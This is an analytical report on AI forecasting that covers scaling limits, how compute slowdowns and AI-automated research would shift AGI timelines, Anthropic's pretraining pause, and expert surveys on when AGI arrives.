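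This record is a good reason to doubt any claim that models will keep failing a particular test for long, but it's weaker evidence that they will overcome every shortfall. People usually write tests that a computer can score, and RL prepares models best for those tests. Abilities that are hard to score, such as knowing when to abandon a research project, rarely appear on the old lists, so we can't infer much from those lists about whether models will acquire them.

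Developers can also work around a weakness without changing the model. Frozen parameters matter less if a system can keep good notes and search everything it has done. OpenAI now lets Astra do both in Codex, its programming tool. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 test with code tools, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. People can also do more with a notebook and a computer, and using them at work is considered legitimate. It is unknown whether such aids can replace lasting learning over years.

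RL can also target a weakness directly. Epoch suggested in July that companies could probably improve results on Earthborne Rangers by training for similar games, but hadn't made it a priority. Some of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found also look fixable by training. A developer could reward agents for using their whole budget well, or for starting again when an approach fails. But if each weakness needs its own training, the model isn't generalising as a person would, which partly supports Sutskever's point. That may not matter to a company that wants to automate programming, but it matters a great deal for work where nobody can list the necessary skills in advance.

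### Would a limit on scale make a shortfall last?

Sceptics argue that AI systems will continue to fall short of people because they still lack some abilities and scaling is near its limit. These two premises support each other less than they seem to. If scale can't supply a missing ability, a limit on scale won't delay it, and its arrival depends on when somebody finds the right method. A limit would delay the ability if scale can supply it, but then the system doesn't need a new method. A sceptic who believes both that scale is running out and that it was never going to be enough therefore needs separate evidence for each claim.

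Which input is limited also matters. A shortage of new web text would make larger base models harder to train, but developers could still record robots at work or give agents better memory. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving the model's reasoning added 37 points to Astra's best score without additional training. OpenAI had earlier raised its capability scores by 22 points with almost no change in pretraining loss.

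The questions aren't fully independent, because researchers need compute to find new methods. If compute stopped growing, a company would have fewer chips for experiments, and investors might become less patient. A limit on scale would therefore slow but not stop the search for a missing ingredient. Better research judgement in models would speed up the search, since agents could help with it. That makes weak research judgement the most important shortfall here for anyone trying to predict the others.

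### Too small, or the wrong kind of system?

Some results would help to separate the two explanations.

| Test | Expected if systems are too small | Expected if they are the wrong kind |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same design with 100 times the compute | the shortfall shrinks steadily | the shortfall barely changes |
| Count the attempts needed to learn an unfamiliar skill | larger models need fewer, approaching people | all sizes need far more than people |
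| Use RL on some kinds of task, then test very different ones | larger models carry more of the gain over | gains stay close to the trained tasks |
| Let a system work in one job for a year | larger models keep improving for longer | all sizes stop improving early |

The first test is the most direct, and developers could run it on the smaller models they already train to plan large ones. Outsiders can do little more than compare models such as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, whose compute figures are guesses and whose training methods may differ. The result is also easy to misread when scores are close to zero. Under the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, even a large increase in compute has no visible effect on a score that starts low enough. In early 2026 all ARC-AGI-3 scores were below 1%, and half a year later a language model solved most of the games. The early scores could have been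 misread as evidence that language models were the wrong kind of system.

On the second test, evidence from games now favours the current kind of system, though it doesn't show whether size or training made the difference. The third test would need tasks that developers hadn't seen when they trained the model. This is hard to ensure because developers spend billions of dollars on training data and don't publish what is in it. Tasks from Epoch's own office work come close to meeting this requirement, and the best models still fall short on them. The fourth test may be the hardest for today's designs, and it will take at least a year to run.

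## What would slower scaling mean for forecasts of human-level AI?

Forecasts of human-level AI usually extend a trend in AI ability over time. That trend depends on developers using more compute and better methods each year. If those inputs grow more slowly, later milestones will take longer to reach, even if each extra unit of input helps as much as before. The length of the delay depends on when the slowdown begins and whether progress in methods slows along with growth in compute.

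### From inputs to dates

In a simple model, ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to a capability index. The AI Futures Project assumes this in its forecasting model, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the current pace at 15 points a year.

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The threefold figure is an assumption, and the estimates discussed earlier run from 1.9 to 4. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold while efficiency keeps improving as before, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and progress continues at

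ln(4.5) / ln(12) = 61%

of its old speed. An index that had been gaining 15 points a year would gain nine.

Progress in methods might slow too, because researchers need compute for the experiments that improve them. In the third row of the table, efficiency improves at half its old rate on a logarithmic scale. In the last row, efficiency improvements slow by the same proportion as compute growth.

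| Case | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Speed of progress | Time for five years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4× | 3× | 12× | 100% | 5 years |
| Only compute slows | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 61% | 8.3 years |
| Efficiency gains halve | 1.5× | 1.7× | 2.6× | 38% | 13 years |
| Efficiency slows in proportion | 1.5× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 29% | 17 years |

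The assumed rate of efficiency gains matters less than how that rate changes once scaling slows. If the gains continued at the same rate as before, progress would fall to 52% of its previous speed assuming 1.9-fold gains a year, or to 65% assuming fourfold gains.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose compute growth drops at the end of 2028. If human-level AI is four years away at today's pace, its arrival moves from the end of 2030 to 2032 if only compute growth slows, and to 2035 if efficiency gains slow in proportion. If it is ten years away, its arrival moves from the end of 2036 to 2042 in the first case and 2056 in the second. A slowdown therefore matters most to people who already expect human-level AI late.

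### Published models of a slowdown

According to Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, the raw computing power of a leading training system grows about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, between the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and the Abilene site in 2026. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as the amount a dollar buys, which Nesov estimates increases 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050. In the comments, Nesov and a reader agreed that 1.55-fold growth and a date of 2045 were also plausible. Another commenter warned that a halt in spending could slow hardware progress as well, because chip research depends on chip sales. Nesov doesn't particularly expect this slowdown scenario, which assumes that RL fails to work at scale and that no other big advance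 arrives.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, describes a more gradual slowdown. Investors want to see what one round of building earns before they pay for the next, and larger rounds take longer. Buying chips takes about half a year, while building a new chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of delay, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Little sign of a slowdown had appeared by late 2026, at least at Anthropic, where spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year.

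Neither model predicts what AI will be able to do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take that extra step using METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI agent completes half the time. Their model has two parts:

growth in task length = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

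growth in efficiency = k × growth in experimental compute

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm. The 0.45 means that, with methods held fixed, ten times the compute lets a model do tasks 2.8 times as long. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's compute, the compute for each grows at the same rate, and the growth in task length is proportional to that rate. Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth in task length, as in the last row of the table above.

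Whitfill and colleagues checked the first part by comparing models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute. Most of the task lengths were estimates from other benchmarks, and two families are a small sample.

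The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than if the old trend continued. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, and even 50% reliability on week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

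These dates already look too late. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that task length doubles every seven months. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, reports a doubling every four months since 2024. By September the best agents could complete tasks of more than 16 hours with 50% reliability and tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16. Even if each doubling took 14 months, twice as long as Whitfill and colleagues assumed, agents would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2030 and with 80% reliability in 2033.

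The faster doubling is also a problem for the model, because task length began growing faster in 2024 and nothing suggests that compute growth sped up by the same proportion. The two growth rates therefore can't be strictly proportional over short periods. The move to large-scale RL is the most likely reason, and a similar change could soften a future slowdown. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also questions how useful the task-length measure is, after refitting METR's data on 228 tasks with different statistical models.

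### By 2030 or much later?

An 80,000 Hours article on artificial general intelligence (AGI) argues that the slowdown makes the next few years unusually important. It defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. Nobody knows how much compute and research AGI needs, but developers are most likely to reach the required amount while compute and research are growing fastest. Compute and the research workforce can't keep growing at today's rates much beyond 2030. OpenAI, for instance, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and a few more tenfold increases would exhaust the supply of researchers. So either AGI arrives by around 2030, or progress slows and AGI may take much longer.

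The article forecasts that compute growth will fall to about 50% a year if chip factories become the bottleneck. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stops growing quickly. The worked case above gives 3.3 and 6.8 years, so the arithmetic is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than "by 2030 or much later".

For example, a forecaster who has no idea how much effective compute AGI needs might spread the probability evenly over the next 12 tenfold increases. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the chance of reaching AGI is about 9% a year, or 36% by the end of 2030. If only compute growth slows after that, the chance falls to 5.4% a year and the total reaches 90% by the end of 2040. If efficiency gains also slow in proportion, the chance falls to 2.6% a year and the total reaches 62%. AGI is more likely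 to arrive in any given year through 2030 than in any given year afterward, but in both cases the 2030s still hold a lot of the probability.

80,000 Hours reaches a similar view, putting very roughly 40% on a fast scenario in which transformative AI arrives within a few years, 30% on a medium one that ends before 2036, and 30% on everything else. It adds that these figures can easily shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

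The argument also assumes that progress toward AGI can be measured on a single scale. If AGI also needs an ability that scaling can't supply, a slowdown would delay the search for that ability, but the search could still succeed after 2030. Capability scores have kept rising since mid-2025 even though the largest known training run hasn't grown, so the argument works only if every use of compute slows at once.

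### Can AI researchers replace missing compute?

The main reason to doubt a long slowdown is that AI systems may take over the work of improving AI. Better methods could then arrive faster just as chips become scarce.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on how much AI speeds up programming at the leading companies. Its milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that AI already doubles programmers' speed, a gain of 1 over normal speed. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that their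 speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, though the forecasters suspect they overestimated it.

Faster programming speeds up only part of research. As 80,000 Hours points out, if coding takes up half of an engineer's time, making it ten times faster less than doubles the engineer's output. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build or test, and the best agents were still poor at choosing and redesigning experiments in the 2026 tests described earlier.

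The other reply is that experiments need compute. Whitfill and colleagues' main model takes this to its limit, since compute is the only input to better methods in it and extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing. This rules out by assumption what people call a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without more chips. An appendix allows for labour. With the values it takes from other work on OpenAI,

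growth in efficiency = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth in experimental compute + 0.67 × growth in research labour)

Halving compute growth then slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%, if staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year as OpenAI's have.

This formula also gives the amount of AI labour needed to make up for missing compute. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, research labour has to grow 4.6-fold a year to keep efficiency improving threefold. To restore the old 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, efficiency would have to improve eightfold a year, and research labour would have to grow about 21-fold. If the cost of a given AI task kept falling five- to tenfold a year, Epoch AI's rough estimate, a company with a flat budget could run five to ten times as many AI workers of the same quality each year as the year before. That would be enough to keep efficiency improving threefold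 a year, but not to restore the 12-fold growth in effective compute.

Even this probably overstates what AI labour could contribute. In the formula, workers can replace compute without limit, but a thousand times as many researchers sharing one cluster would spend most of their time waiting for their turn. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on. On the other hand, later models would be both cheaper and better workers, and researchers with good judgement need fewer experiments. The result depends mainly on how well labour can replace compute, which nobody has measured at a company where AI does most of the research. The AI Futures Project has recently moved a little towards the sceptics. Its forecasting model now includes the time and compute needed to train a new AI model before better methods can take effect, which makes a very rapid acceleration less likely.

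### A six-week delay worth two or three days

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run shows that some inputs to AI progress can affect forecasts much less than others. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small mainly because research continues while pretraining is on hold, and the eventual run can use what researchers find in the meantime.

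Keeping new models out of research has a larger effect. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. In the same forecasting model, continuing this wait while AI took over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. All these estimates depend on the assumption that AI will soon speed up research a great deal. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, where AI labour adds nothing, the waiting periods would have no effect.

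*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial". He is comparing them with the lead that American companies have over one another, which is rarely more than a few months. A delay can make one company fall behind its competitors and still hardly change when the world reaches a given level of AI.

### What experts expect

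The survey result that sceptics cite most often is from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports a sample of 475 people, 67% of them in academia and 53% in North America. Fewer people may have answered the question about scaling, because respondents could choose which themes to answer. For example, only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied systems (AAAI, 2025).

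The question covered current AI approaches in general, while The Decoder's headline was about language models. It was also about a method, not the date when human-level AI would arrive. A researcher would have answered "unlikely" whether they expected somebody to invent the missing method in 2028 or a century from now.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates, based on a survey of the institute's panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel consists of experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders and economists, and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times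 the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that over half of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and then, if so, the year.

The median expert gave human-level AI an 80% chance of happening. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 if it happens. News reports often leave out that condition. Multiplying the experts' median probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which would put the year when the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

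Company leaders expect AGI much sooner. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

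### Why the dates differ by decades

Differing definitions explain some of the gap. Legg's minimal AGI is a lower bar than beating top professionals in every office job. An automated coder, which Kokotajlo expected by mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026, has to master only one occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires success in every non-physical occupation. It also requires most of a panel to agree that this has happened, which could take years after the first such system appears. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because Hassabis's bar is at least as high as the institute's in some respects and his date is about 20 years earlier.

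Forecasters also make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project now gives dates that assume companies move as fast as is technically feasible. The institute's panellists had to allow for regulation, wars and recessions. Hassabis and Legg can see unreleased models, but they work for a company that benefits if people believe AGI is near.

The survey's date also matters, because people revise their forecasts in response to news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters and finds that almost all who changed their estimates in 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The AAAI survey predates most of the results in this report, including nearly all the progress from large-scale RL.

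The institute's panel also seems to expect a sharp slowdown. When its survey opened, the best agents could complete 1.5-hour software tasks at 80% reliability. The median expert expected them to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies one doubling every year and a half or more, compared with one every four to seven months recently. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, already close to the 3.4 hours the experts expected by the end of the year. In September, however, the best figure was still about three hours.

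Someone may therefore forecast a late date for AGI because they think it needs much more progress, because they expect progress to slow, or both. Suppose they expect compute growth to fall at the end of 2028, as in the worked case. If they also expect efficiency gains to slow in proportion, a forecast of 2050 implies that AGI needs only about eight more years of progress at today's pace. If they expect only compute growth to slow, it implies about 15 years. Someone who expects AI researchers to keep progress at full speed would have to believe that AGI needs more than 20 years of progress at that pace to forecast 2050.
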